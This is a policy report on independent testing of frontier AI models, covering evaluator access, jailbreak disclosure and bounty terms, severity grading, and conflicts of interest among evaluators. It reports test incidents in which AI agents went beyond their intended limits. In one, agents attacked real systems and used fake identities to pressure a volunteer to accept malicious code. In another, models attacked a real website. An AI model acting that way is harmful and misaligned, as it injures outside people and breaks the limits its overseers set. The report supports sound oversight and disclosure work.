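### Why developers limit access

Developers have good reasons for caution. Testers who learn how a filter fails have information that would help an attacker. Charnock and colleagues add that the probabilities behind a model's words can reveal details of its design, and that evaluators who work for several companies might carry know-how from one to another. Deep access also takes staff time to set up and supervise. The Frontier Model Forum therefore recommends giving assessors "only the minimum information necessary", and only after they have shown that they can protect it.

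METR's experience shows that the security risk is real. In March 2026, attackers stole a key to publicly available models from a researcher's personal server, where a faulty app had left the login check switched off. They used it for three weeks and ran up usage worth about $600,000. METR was slow to notice, partly because its own tests use so much computing. In May, hackers who may have been looking for access to frontier models repeatedly probed its systems. Around the same time, METR accidentally exposed a database that included some outputs from private models. An independent researcher reported the flaw, and METR found no sign that the attackers had read the data.

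Critics reply that developers who control access also control what evaluators can ask. Brundage and colleagues note that developers can strongly influence the timing and scope of assessments that use non-public information. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that testers have to stay on companies' "good side" because access is voluntary. He attributes the short testing windows and limited connections to that dependence.

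The Hugging Face investigation supports both sides. OpenAI protected its secrets by having the investigators work in its offices, while still letting them read unredacted transcripts. But it also set the dates they would study and excluded its own investigation and planned fixes. Readers can therefore learn a good deal from the METR report about what the agents did, but not whether OpenAI responded well. Secrecy alone doesn't explain that limit, but timing may, since OpenAI was still investigating when the outsiders arrived.

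Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage most of the risks with measures common in other industries, such as temporary accounts, supervised reading rooms and non-disclosure agreements. These would let outside evaluators see more without taking sensitive material away, but would not give them any say over which questions they may investigate.

### When tests reached real systems

Outside evaluators were involved in several of the 2026 cyber tests in which models reached real systems. In July, one of them, UK AISI, gave seven models a hacking challenge on a simulated network. It deliberately ran the test with internet access on and the developers' cyber filters off, to measure what the models could do under realistic conditions.

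According to UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organizations in 10 of the 122 runs. Of the 19 actions counted, 17 came from Claude Mythos 5 and two from GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press a volunteer to accept it, but the volunteer refused. UK AISI has found no resulting harm but acknowledges that harm was sometimes only narrowly avoided.

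The institute had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. Its general security systems detected unusual traffic on July 28, three days after the activity began, and staff contained it within about an hour. Some instructions had also wrongly led agents to believe that they could solve the task only by going beyond its intended limits.

OpenAI (2026) says that Irregular told models they had no internet access, but an error had left them connected. The fictional company they were supposed to attack shared its name with a real website, and some models attacked the real one. Irregular says incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. They were hard to spot because the models were supposed to be hacking, so nearly everything in the logs looked suspicious.

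All four of Anthropic's incidents also happened in tests that a single outside partner built. Anthropic doesn't name the partner, but it was probably Irregular, which says one of its customers first disclosed the problem on July 30, the day Anthropic published its first report.

Evaluators get the best evidence about a model's abilities by removing its safeguards and giving it realistic tools, but this also makes the test most dangerous to outsiders. An evaluator therefore has to stop the model from harming others on the internet, as well as protect its own systems from theft. UK AISI is adding live monitoring and tighter network controls, and will require staff to justify internet access for each test. Irregular plans to review its tests before every run, because someone could register the name of a test's fictional company as a real web address at any time.

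Developers are also tightening their terms. Partners must now meet Anthropic's requirements before they run unreleased models without cyber safeguards, and OpenAI said in August that it would review how it grants internet access and reduced safeguards. Such rules could prevent a repeat, but they may be expensive for small organizations to meet. After its own security problems, METR hired a security lead and made plans to add a full-time engineer.

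## Permission to test and freedom to publish

The stricter terms that developers adopted after the 2026 incidents apply to testers they invited. Many people who find jailbreaks have no agreement with the developer beyond the usage policy that every customer accepts. They have to work out for themselves whether the company wants to hear what they found.

*AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) describes an attempt to report a jailbreak to a developer. In October 2025 Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety nonprofit MATS, emailed a universal jailbreak to the address that SpaceXAI, then called xAI, gives for reporting problems with its models. The email included screenshots of dangerous answers and redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated response.

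Barton-Cooper and co-author Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, argue that outsiders have no safe and reliable way to tell AI companies about jailbreaks. Both look for jailbreaks professionally and would benefit from the changes they propose, but they also know the existing channels from using them.

### Permission to test

Testing a safeguard means asking a model for something its developer forbids. For its public ranking, FAR.AI counted an attack as successful only if the model gave substantial, actionable help with the harmful request (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026, *AI Security Leaderboard*). A successful tester has therefore obtained the kind of answer the safeguards exist to prevent. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that even probing for harmful outputs violates developers' usage policies.

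Testers with good intentions can still be blocked, because a model or filter usually can't verify their intentions. Anthropic's filters for Fable 5 aim to block penetration testing, in which security professionals break into a system with its owner's permission. Anthropic accepts that this is part of defenders' daily work and says it differs from an attack in "who is doing the work, and under what authorization". It expects to keep blocking such requests until it has better ways to limit access to legitimate users. People who test the filters face the same problem, because their requests have to look like an attacker's.

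Developers could deal with part of the risk by offering a safe harbour, a promise not to sue or ban researchers who test in good faith and follow the developer's rules. Longpre (2025) said in an April talk, *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough*, that most major software and many large AI systems had such protection for traditional security flaws, but that researchers who found other kinds of AI flaw had none. More than a year later, Barton-Cooper and Gleave find that safe harbours still may not clearly apply to jailbreaks, because companies often exclude jailbreaks from their standard security channels. A researcher could therefore have legal protection when reporting a faulty login page on a chatbot's website, but not when reporting that the chatbot explains how to make a weapon.

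Even a broad safe harbour is only a promise by one company. It can't stop a prosecutor from bringing a case, and it doesn't cover tests of another company's model.

### Where finders can report a jailbreak

When Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote their essay in August 2026, they knew of only two frontier developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, that had a specific route for reporting jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI excluded jailbreaks from any disclosure programmes they had, which covered conventional security problems such as access to other people's accounts. The table shows the main routes the essay describes.

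| Route | Who can use it | Terms or response |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's bounties for CBRN jailbreaks | People the company accepts | Finders sign a confidentiality agreement and need consent to publish |
| Anthropic's cyber programme for Fable 5 | Anyone | No payment or confidentiality agreement; finders coordinate publication with Anthropic and may tell other developers |
| Google's feedback button and legal form | Any user | No way to describe the method, and no promise of action |
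| SpaceXAI's safety address | Anyone | Barton-Cooper received only an automated reply |

Google has argued that a disclosure programme is unsuitable for jailbreaks because fixing them takes "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, saying that some defences can use a few examples to block a whole class of jailbreaks. Even if Google is right about how long a fix takes, its engineers could start work on one sooner if they had a report explaining the jailbreak method.

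The two authors think outside pressure explains why Anthropic is so much more open about cyber jailbreaks than about biological ones. Days after Fable 5 launched, the US government cut off access to it because of an alleged cyber jailbreak. When the government lifted the restrictions, Anthropic announced that it would open the cyber channel, as Quartz (2026) reported. The timing supports the authors' explanation. But Anthropic may also think it more dangerous to publish methods for getting biological weapons advice, since hacking techniques have many more defensive uses.

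The essay also suggests that developers may ignore reports because they fear lawsuits. A written record that a company knew about a danger could later help someone prove negligence, as legal scholars warned in 2024. As evidence, the essay cites OpenAI's support in April 2026 for a bill to limit developers' liability for mass harm, a position OpenAI later walked back. This shows that OpenAI cared about lawsuits, but not that any company has left a report unanswered because of them. OpenAI is also one of the two developers that accept jailbreak reports.

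### Who decides how serious a jailbreak is

Evaluators who get a report to the right team still have to persuade it that the problem is serious. Developers grade jailbreaks themselves, often by unpublished rules, and one may give top severity to a finding that barely interests another. Personal contacts inside the companies give evaluators only limited influence. In Gleave's experience, developers listen to FAR.AI but dispute the severity of its findings, set their own timetable for fixes and don't guarantee action.

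Developers have a reason to grade reports low, because they like to announce that their models withstood outside attacks. Outsiders can't tell how often this incentive affects the grades without seeing both the rules and the reports.

Anthropic's draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks makes one set of rules public, and Anthropic can't lower a grade below the score that the rules produce. The draft also shows how much judgement the scoring takes. In one example, a jailbreak lets a model find Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in widely used software. The jailbreak would have been serious in December 2021, when no other tool could find the flaw, but it would score zero today because every scanner detects it. Graders therefore have to know what attackers can do without the model, and experts may disagree about that.

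0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* gives a higher score to a jailbreak that works on models from many companies, while Anthropic's measure of breadth counts how many hacking tasks, targets or types of attack a jailbreak works on. A jailbreak that defeats ten companies' models on a single task could score high on 0DIN's measure and low on Anthropic's.

The developers' own industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, has since proposed a common scale for rating jailbreaks. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reported in November 2026 that the scale would follow the style of CVSS, the scoring system that security teams use for software flaws. It would grade jailbreaks by the capabilities they provide, their scope and how easy they are to deploy. These criteria closely match three of Anthropic's four factors. Anthropic developed its draft with Amazon, Google and Microsoft, all Forum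 members, so the proposal probably builds on that work.

The Forum's director, Meserole (2026), told a congressional subcommittee in June that the Forum was an "industry-supported non-profit" with six member firms: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. If all six adopted a common scale, a "high" rating from one could mean roughly the same as a "high" from another. That would be an improvement, and developers know a lot about how attackers use their models. But a common scale wouldn't stop a company from grading its own failures leniently, and it might not bind SpaceXAI, which is not a member. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want government and industry standards bodies to turn the companies' work into a standard that no single developer controls.

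### What a finder may publish

A finder who joins one of the CBRN bounties gives up most control over publication. Anthropic's terms, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote them, forbid participants to disclose "any jailbreaks/vulnerabilities (even resolved ones) outside of the Program without express consent". Under OpenAI's terms, "All prompts, completions, findings, and communications are covered by NDA" (non-disclosure agreement).

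The need to protect users while a developer works on a fix hardly justifies secrecy about jailbreaks it has already fixed. There could be other reasons for secrecy, for instance if the old method would help attackers find a new one. But that would justify withholding only the method, and the terms also cover the fact that the jailbreak existed. Without consent, a participant apparently can't tell the public how many serious jailbreaks were reported to a company or how long it took to fix them.

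The agreements could also leave other companies' users exposed. A universal jailbreak often works on several developers' models, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that the terms don't clearly let a finder warn the other developers. The first company could fix its own model while the same jailbreak kept working elsewhere. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*, from February 2026, reports that the Forum's members have shared collections of jailbreaks with one another. Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask for public figures on how much the companies use this arrangement.

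Researchers in ordinary software security used to accept an embargo, usually of a few months, after which they could publish. According to the essay, the spread of confidentiality agreements in bug bounties weakened that custom. It quotes Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, asking why anyone would sign such an agreement to tell an organization what is wrong with it.

Some people refuse to sign, though the evidence for this is mostly anecdotal. On Hacker News, for example, people complained about OpenAI's biology bounty for GPT-5.5, and one person with relevant interests called the agreement "a lot to ask". Those who refuse keep the right to publish but have no safe way to report a dangerous biological jailbreak. According to Longpre, people who find AI flaws tend to stay silent, email one company or post on social media. Anthropic has warned that without legitimate,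 well-paid channels, a malicious researcher might sell a jailbreak on the black market.

### Proposals for a shared reporting system

Longpre and more than 30 co-authors from machine learning, software security, law and other fields had already proposed an alternative in *Position* (Longpre, Klyman et al., 2025). They call for standard flaw reports and rules of conduct for researchers. They also want developers to run disclosure programmes that cover many kinds of flaw and include legal safe harbours, and they propose shared systems for sending each report to everyone affected.

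In the talk, Longpre explained that the finder would report a problem on a form, with enough detail for a company to reproduce it and judge its urgency. If a jailbreak worked on models from Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, all four would receive the report. A report about poisoned training data might also go to the company that supplied the data. Longpre argued for opening this to the public because in-house teams can't cover every use of a product that about a billion people were using in dozens of languages. A doctor or a speaker of a less common language might notice something the developer's testers would miss.

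Barton-Cooper and Gleave's plan starts with changes each developer could make now. Confidentiality agreements would still cover full prompts and harmful answers, but finders could describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period. They could also warn governments and other affected developers. Developers would accept reports all year and publish their grading rules in enough detail for an expert to apply them. If a finder disputed a grade, an independent expert could review it. The developer could overrule the expert only with its leadership's approval and would have to include such cases in published statistics.

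Later, an independent clearing house would receive reports, check who had sent them and grade them by a common standard. It would notify all the affected companies and relevant government bodies at once, then coordinate the fixes and the publication date. It would also pay bounties with the developers' money and publish how long each model's fixes took. The paper's example is the CERT Coordination Center at the Software Engineering Institute, which has done much of this for ordinary software since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from six American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI flaws into that centre's existing process.

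A clearing house would address the cross-company problem better than six separate bounties could. But its large collection of working jailbreaks would make it a target for thieves, and METR's stolen key shows how hard security can be for a small organization. A clearing house could notify a company like SpaceXAI, but it would need the company's cooperation, or a law, to get a fix. The FLARE-AI paper acknowledges that FLARE-AI also depends on developers choosing to engage.

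### How far staged disclosure protects the public

The case for secrecy is strongest before the developer fixes a jailbreak, because anyone who reads a working one can use it at once. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite a report that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members to jailbreak models for help with weapons and attacks. They agree that people who find powerful jailbreaks should not post them openly.

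Software security is only a partial guide to publishing flaws in AI safeguards. When someone publishes a flaw in a program, thousands of organizations that run it can install an update or switch off the affected feature. Users of a hosted AI model can't repair its safeguards, so they gain less from the technical details. They can still use the general result, for example to choose another model, and other developers can check whether their own models share the weakness.

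FAR.AI tried to separate these audiences when it published its ranking. Before release, it sent an unredacted report to frontier companies so that they could correct factual errors and improve their security. The public version leaves out operational details. Governments, AI safety institutes, frontier developers and established security researchers can request the full version, but must explain how they intend to use it. The companies could comment, but Timm and colleagues don't mention a right to block publication like the one in the bounty terms.

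Redaction keeps useful information from attackers even though most of the techniques FAR.AI used came from public sources. FAR.AI adapted those techniques because it expected developers to have blocked the exact wording of widely shared prompts. An experienced tester who chose which techniques to combine also found far more universal jailbreaks than random search did. An attacker would therefore learn much more from a list of combinations that worked than from a general description of the techniques.

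The advance notice was probably less useful. The results date from the week of July 13, and *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* came out on July 29, so the companies had the final results for little more than two weeks at most. The report doesn't mention any fixes made during that period. Two weeks is enough to correct a wrong number but may be too short to rebuild a filter. It is also much shorter than the embargo of a few months that Gleave's essay describes as the old custom. FAR.AI's better defence is that it withheld the working attacks, so it was not relying on the companies to fix everything by July 29.

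Redaction also makes the findings harder to check. The public can't rerun the successful attacks or read the full answers to see whether they were dangerous, so people have to trust FAR.AI's account, much as they have to trust a developer's system card. Giving outside experts access reduces this problem if FAR.AI also approves people who might criticize its work.

How long an embargo should last depends on how quickly developers can block a jailbreak, which Google and the two authors dispute. If it usually takes days or weeks, a fixed deadline protects users and gives slow companies a reason to hurry. If it takes years, the deadline could pass while the attack still works, so the finder should publish only a general warning. Published data on past repair times would help settle the dispute, but the current bounty agreements bar participants from sharing it without consent.

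An embargo is even less useful for models that people can download, because the developer can't repair the copies already in use. Publication also doesn't guarantee that the next version will be safer. When Struppek and colleagues tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a public jailbreak written for its predecessor worked without changes. DeepSeek could have tried that jailbreak on the new model before release.

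## Who pays evaluators, and the conflicts of interest that follow

FAR.AI decided for itself what to publish about the developers in its ranking. But one of them, OpenAI, had earlier invited FAR.AI to test unreleased models and could do so again. Many evaluators of frontier AI similarly judge companies whose cooperation they need, and some also need the companies' money.

Evaluators depend most directly on the company they check when that company chooses and pays them, an arrangement known as the auditee-pays model. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes this as the common arrangement in markets as different as financial accounting, food safety and environmental standards.

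### How honest evaluators can produce lenient results

Suppose three honest firms test safeguards. One counts any partly useful answer as a successful attack, another counts only complete instructions, and the third falls in between. A developer that wants to launch on time will be tempted to hire the firm that counts only complete instructions. That firm then grows while the strictest one loses clients, so published results become more favourable even though nobody has altered a finding.

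Repeat business can have a similar effect inside a single firm. Safeguard testing produces many unclear cases, such as the 11 candidate breaks in Fable 5.1 that Anthropic decided its policy allowed. A contractor that hopes for more work has little to gain from arguing about them, and may not notice that it is being lenient. Duflo and colleagues cite earlier psychological work suggesting that auditors who are deeply involved in a client's interests can't remain impartial, however hard they try.

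A 2011 study compared two credit rating agencies that rated the same companies. The companies paid one agency, and investors paid the other. Their ratings differed more where the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

An evaluator that charges nothing can still depend on a developer for access. According to research summarized in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), developers decide who gets access to their models and in what form, and researchers who probe the models risk losing that access. An evaluator that needs early access has much the same reason to avoid offending the developer as a firm that needs the next contract.

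### A trial with 473 factories

The best experimental evidence on auditors paid by the companies they audit comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, heavily polluting plants there have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured its pollution and reported to the state regulator.

The system had several protections on paper. Auditors needed technical qualifications and had to renew their certificates every two years. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify anyone who filed a false report. Even so, the regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Plants that reported paying for an audit paid about 24,000 rupees on average. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common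 kind in the study, cost about 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

The researchers and the regulator tested a different system on all 473 plants that had to submit this kind of audit in the industrial regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly assigned 233 plants to new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones. 3ie, which funds impact studies and supported this one, calls it the first randomized controlled trial of an environmental regulation.

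Under the new rules, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work. Staff from independent engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how well their readings matched these re-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

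Late in the second year, the researchers also sent re-checkers to a sample of plants under the old rules. They found that in 29% of readings there, the auditors had reported pollution within the legal limit when it was really above it. Many of these false readings were just under the limit.

Under the new rules, false passes were 80% less common. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once and reported more truthfully under the new ones, which suggests that the incentives made the difference. Plants under the new rules also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The biggest cuts came at the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties.

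The researchers introduced all the changes together, so the trial can't show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. If plants could still choose their auditors, auditors known for leniency would still win customers despite the re-checks. Random assignment would fail if the fee didn't cover the work, and without re-checks an auditor could take a higher fee without doing the work. The researchers did find separate, non-experimental evidence that the accuracy bonus helped.

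### What carries over to AI testing

A developer that chooses its testers can favour lenient ones. It also benefits when a result falls just short of counting as a failure. For example, if a jailbreak narrowly misses the developer's definition of "universal", the developer can announce that testers found no universal jailbreaks.

Gujarat's old rules included auditor qualifications, rotation and the threat of losing a licence, which resemble many proposals for AI evaluators. These protections did not prevent widespread false reporting while plants still chose and paid their auditors. But the regulator barely reviewed the reports, so the same protections might work better with stronger enforcement.

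The size of the effect probably does not carry over to AI evaluation. Many Gujarat auditors seem to have skipped measurements, and there is no comparable evidence about AI evaluators. Duflo and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to other sectors.

Pollution is also easier to re-check than safeguards. A second inspector can take a sample from the same outlet and compare the two numbers. A search for jailbreaks is open-ended, so a second team may find something the first missed simply because it was more skilled or luckier.

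Random assignment would also be harder than in the trial, where 34 audit firms shared the work in the second year. There are only a few frontier developers, and few evaluators can test their safeguards, especially in a specialized field like biology. If only two or three teams are qualified, a developer can guess which one will be assigned and build a relationship with all of them.

Gujarat's plants were legally required to submit an audit, and those that didn't faced closure and disconnection from water and electricity. About three in ten still submitted nothing in a typical year. A frontier developer, by contrast, can usually decline to give a tester early access.

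### Who depends on whom

METR and Apollo Research, two of the outside evaluators that tested GPT-5, have opposite rules on payment. METR says it has not accepted funding from AI companies. It relies on donations and a small income from a contract with the European AI Office, and it refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies. But it does accept "significant free tokens", meaning free use of the companies' models, which is valuable because METR's tests use a lot of computing.

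Apollo Research argues in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that evaluators deserve fair pay, and it generally asks clients for the market rate. It refuses any fee that depends on the result, and it does not take other grants or investments from organizations it evaluates. Employees with a financial interest in a company do not take part in evaluating it.

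The ban on side payments deals with a well-known danger. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) gives the example of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing it, and ignored signs of fraud. Apollo's rules would prohibit many such arrangements, but Apollo still has a reason to want its clients to come back. METR has no fees to lose, but a developer could withdraw METR's access and tokens.

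FAR.AI's main funders in 2025 were Open Philanthropy, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and UK AISI, according to *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*. None of these is a developer. FAR.AI also earns money from its CBRN contract with the European AI Office. The newsletter describes FAR.AI's tests for OpenAI and Anthropic but does not mention whether either company paid for them.

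FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, is on METR's board and the EU AI Act's Scientific Panel, according to his biography beside the essay by Barton-Cooper and Gleave. The panel is a group of experts that advises the AI Office, which is a client of FAR.AI. Gleave also once worked briefly at Google DeepMind.

These connections matter most when people treat several organizations' findings as independent confirmation of each other. If METR re-checked FAR.AI's ranking, for example, it would be checking the work of one of its board members. UK AISI funds both nonprofits and tests many of the same models itself.

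Gray Swan, which also tested GPT-5's safeguards, has a closer tie to a developer. Its chief scientist, Zico Kolter, joined OpenAI's board in 2024 and has chaired the board's safety and security committee. An outsider would need to know whether Kolter took part in hiring Gray Swan, or in any decision that relied on its results, to judge how much the tie matters.

Staff also move between evaluators and developers. METR's chief executive worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, and UK AISI's chief technology officer led OpenAI's governance team. Miles Brundage led policy research at OpenAI before he founded AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes audits of AI companies. According to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*, some of AVERI's $7.5 million in funding came from AI company employees. Brundage says these donors "know where the bodies are buried"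 and want more accountability. He may be right, but METR refuses money from such donors.

These ties don't prove that anyone distorted a result, but they show where an outsider should look for bias. FAR.AI's work testing models for OpenAI did not stop Gleave from publicly criticizing the secrecy terms in OpenAI's jailbreak bounty.

### If FAR.AI's partners rank high

If developers that have worked with FAR.AI do well in its ranking, one explanation is that FAR.AI found weaknesses in their safeguards during earlier testing and the developers fixed them. This would be a good result, though perhaps a narrow one, because a developer may have learned to block the techniques FAR.AI tends to use while remaining vulnerable to others.

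Another explanation is that the relationship shaped the test. FAR.AI chose which techniques to use and decided which answers gave substantial help. A tester who wants to keep working with a developer could unintentionally judge close cases in its favour. Running the same attacks on every developer's models reduces this bias but does not remove it, because the choice of attacks can itself favour one developer. The relationship could also hurt a partner's score, since a tester who knows how a safeguard works has a better chance of defeating it.

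The table shows some evidence that would help to tell the two explanations apart.

| Check | If testing improved the safeguards | If the relationship shaped the test |
|---|---|---|
| Graders score the answers without knowing which developer's model wrote them | Scores stay about the same | Partners' scores get worse |
| A team with no ties to the developers attacks the same models in its own way | Partners still do better | The partners' lead shrinks |
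| FAR.AI and the developers publish dated records of weaknesses, fixes and retests | Partners' results improve after specific fixes | The fixes don't explain the partners' lead |

If the partners' lead shrank when a separate team attacked the models, the reason could also be that the partners had only learned to block FAR.AI's usual techniques. FAR.AI could test for this by attacking every model with new techniques that it had never shown to a developer, and having graders score the answers blind. If the partners lost their lead even then, narrow fixes would be the more likely explanation.

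A partner's high ranking may also have nothing to do with FAR.AI, because developers that invite outside testers may spend more on safety in general. Comparing each partner's results before and after FAR.AI's work would help show whether that work made a difference. The evidence would be stronger if developers with similar safety budgets but no connection to FAR.AI did not improve over the same period.

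Some of this evidence is easier to collect if testers plan for it. In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of government bodies from nine countries and the EU, published *Best Practice*, its advice for outside evaluators. The network describes preregistration, in which researchers settle their methods and aims before they collect data, as good practice. It also advises evaluators to keep full logs, record the exact model version and settings, and compare automated graders with human ones. An evaluator who did all this would have less room to favour a partner, and outsiders could more easily spot any favouritism.

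The document covers automated tests of what models can do and expressly excludes attacks on safeguards. None of its sections deals with payment or conflicts of interest. It does acknowledge that outside evaluators will often be short of resources, and says it is still an open question which of its recommendations they should put first.

### Whether nonprofit status solves the problem

Nonprofits have no shareholders who want a return, and some, like METR, refuse developers' money. Fathom, a philanthropically funded nonprofit that promotes independent verification of AI, makes a similar pledge in *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* to take no money from corporations, including frontier developers.

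METR's experience shows that refusing company money is not enough to make an evaluator independent. For its report on the risks of AI agents inside four companies in early 2026, METR secured better terms than it had under some earlier agreements, and the companies had no right to approve the final text. But any company could drop out partway through without METR telling the public. Companies could also redact their non-public information, and METR set "a relatively high bar" for objecting to redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant.

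METR disclosed all this voluntarily and says its need for good relationships with companies influenced these decisions. It stands by its conclusions, and its openness makes them more credible. Still, readers can't know whether a fifth company joined and then left because it disliked what METR was finding.

METR also tried to avoid inviting comparisons between the companies. FAR.AI could publish a ranking partly because it tested public models and did not need anyone's consent. Evaluators, nonprofits and firms alike, may therefore have to choose between getting more access to a company and being free to compare it with its competitors.

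Philanthropy also creates dependence, because a few donors support much of this work. METR's list of supporters includes three of FAR.AI's four main funders: Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and UK AISI. The fourth, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), gave Epoch AI, a nonprofit that runs AI benchmarks, more than $22 million in October 2026 alone, according to Epoch's *Funders*. If one of these donors changed its priorities, several organizations could lose money at once. Koivula and Tlaie call philanthropic support for evaluators unpredictable and insufficient.

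An evaluator that relies on donations has some reason to stress failures, just as a contractor has some reason to play them down, and this could bias its results. Many people who fund AI safety work worry about catastrophic risks, and a dramatic finding can help persuade them to give. In its 2025 newsletter, FAR.AI announced critical vulnerabilities in GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, and later said it had room for up to $4 million more a year for work that included red-teaming. This does not show that FAR.AI exaggerated its findings.

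A shared outlook is harder to measure. An adviser to ControlAI, a group that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, argues in *How the flagship project of the AI Safety Community ended up helping* that evaluators and developers share friends, career paths and assumptions. Evaluators may then test for the dangers developers already worry about, and soften their judgements to seem reasonable to people they know. The adviser also reports that insiders feel unable to criticize AI companies publicly for fear of losing access. Those insiders are anonymous, so the claim is hard to check, though METR's account of its own decisions gives it some support.

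One commenter replied that financial regulators also hire from the banks, because few other people understand the business well enough. The commenter thought it fairer to criticize evaluators' specific decisions than their associations. Few people have the skills to test a frontier model's safeguards, which is a good reason not to exclude former developer staff. But evaluators' specific decisions are often confidential, so outsiders may have little besides the associations to judge by.

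### Remedies and what they cost

Disclosure is the easiest remedy. Rankers could state beside each developer's name whether they had tested its models before, who paid and when. Evaluators have also begun to write common rules. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes AEF-1, which METR staff helped to write, as a standard on the independence, access and transparency of third-party evaluations. A new group of evaluators probably planned to release this standard at the launch event advertised in Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum*. The speakers included staff from METR, SecureBio, AVERI and Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI systems.

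Evaluators know which terms developers try to impose, so they are well placed to write such a standard, but they also benefit if it is easy for them to meet. Readers who learn of a tie still don't know how much to discount the result. Disclosure can also conflict with confidentiality. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) lists funding and relationships with labs among the subjects of its confidentiality policy. Some of that information is public, but an evaluator that has agreed to keep a relationship secret can't fully disclose it.

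Limits on equity address the conflict that arises when an evaluator's staff own shares in a developer. Koivula and Tlaie point out that evaluators may recruit from AI companies, whose former employees often can't sell their shares for some time. Someone with a large stake could lose money by publishing a damaging report. Apollo's solution is to keep such people out of the evaluation, but a small team may then lose the person who best understands the model.

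Brundage and colleagues also want cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction between developers and auditors. An evaluator would then have less reason to please a company that might soon employ them. But the wait would shrink an already small pool of experts, and a long wait could discourage people from doing evaluation work at all.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) argues that replacing evaluators regularly can reduce the bias that comes with familiarity. But replacing them also loses knowledge of a developer's safeguards, which is why OpenAI likes to bring testers back. In the United States, three former heads of the financial markets regulator supported compulsory rotation of company auditors after the Enron scandal, but the 2002 reform law did not include it.

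Pooled funding goes further because the developer no longer pays its evaluators directly. Koivula and Tlaie propose that each leading company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI to a common fund. They estimated this at roughly $10 million to $50 million per company at the time, similar to what large American companies pay for financial audits. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, choose and pay the evaluators, rotate them, and give them a protected way to report interference.

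The two authors suggest that the Frontier Model Forum start the fund by bringing the founding members together and providing the first money. That would be quick, but the Forum belongs to the developers, and whoever appoints the fund's managers could favour lenient evaluators much as a single company can. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) treats collecting the money and distributing it as separate design problems, and most of the influence lies in the distribution. A voluntary fund also cannot bind developers that refuse to join, and a member could pay its full share but give the chosen evaluator only a week with the model.

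Random assignment would make it harder for anyone, including the fund's managers, to steer work to a friendly evaluator. Its main drawback is that evaluators would be less suited to the jobs they were given. The fund could draw names separately for biology and cybersecurity, but then each list would be very short.

The cheapest re-check would be to have a second team grade a random sample of the first team's transcripts. The second team could also rerun recorded attacks on the same version of the model, which is the closest equivalent to repeating a pollution reading. The developer would have to preserve that version, including its filters, and more people would handle working jailbreaks. Searching for jailbreaks from scratch would cost the most. Missing one jailbreak would not prove that an evaluator was lenient, but an evaluator that repeatedly missed what others found would need to explain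 why.

Someone also has to act on the results of re-checks. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors", a nonprofit that could revoke an evaluator's accreditation. The government would have to approve its standards. They model it on the body that has overseen the auditors of American public companies since the 2002 reform. Others would rely on insurers, because insurers lose money when they believe a false safety claim.

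Rankings of public models could be re-checked much sooner. FAR.AI already lets approved researchers request its full report, and it could pick a random sample of results for a team with no ties to it or to the developers to re-check. That team would not need any developer's consent, but it would have to work quickly because developers can change their filters at any time.

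## How FAR.AI's public ranking of safeguards is calculated

FAR.AI's ranking compares Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 by how many universal jailbreaks FAR.AI found against each model and how much it cost to find one. FAR.AI accessed the models through their developers' paid APIs, so it attacked each model together with any filters the company runs around it.

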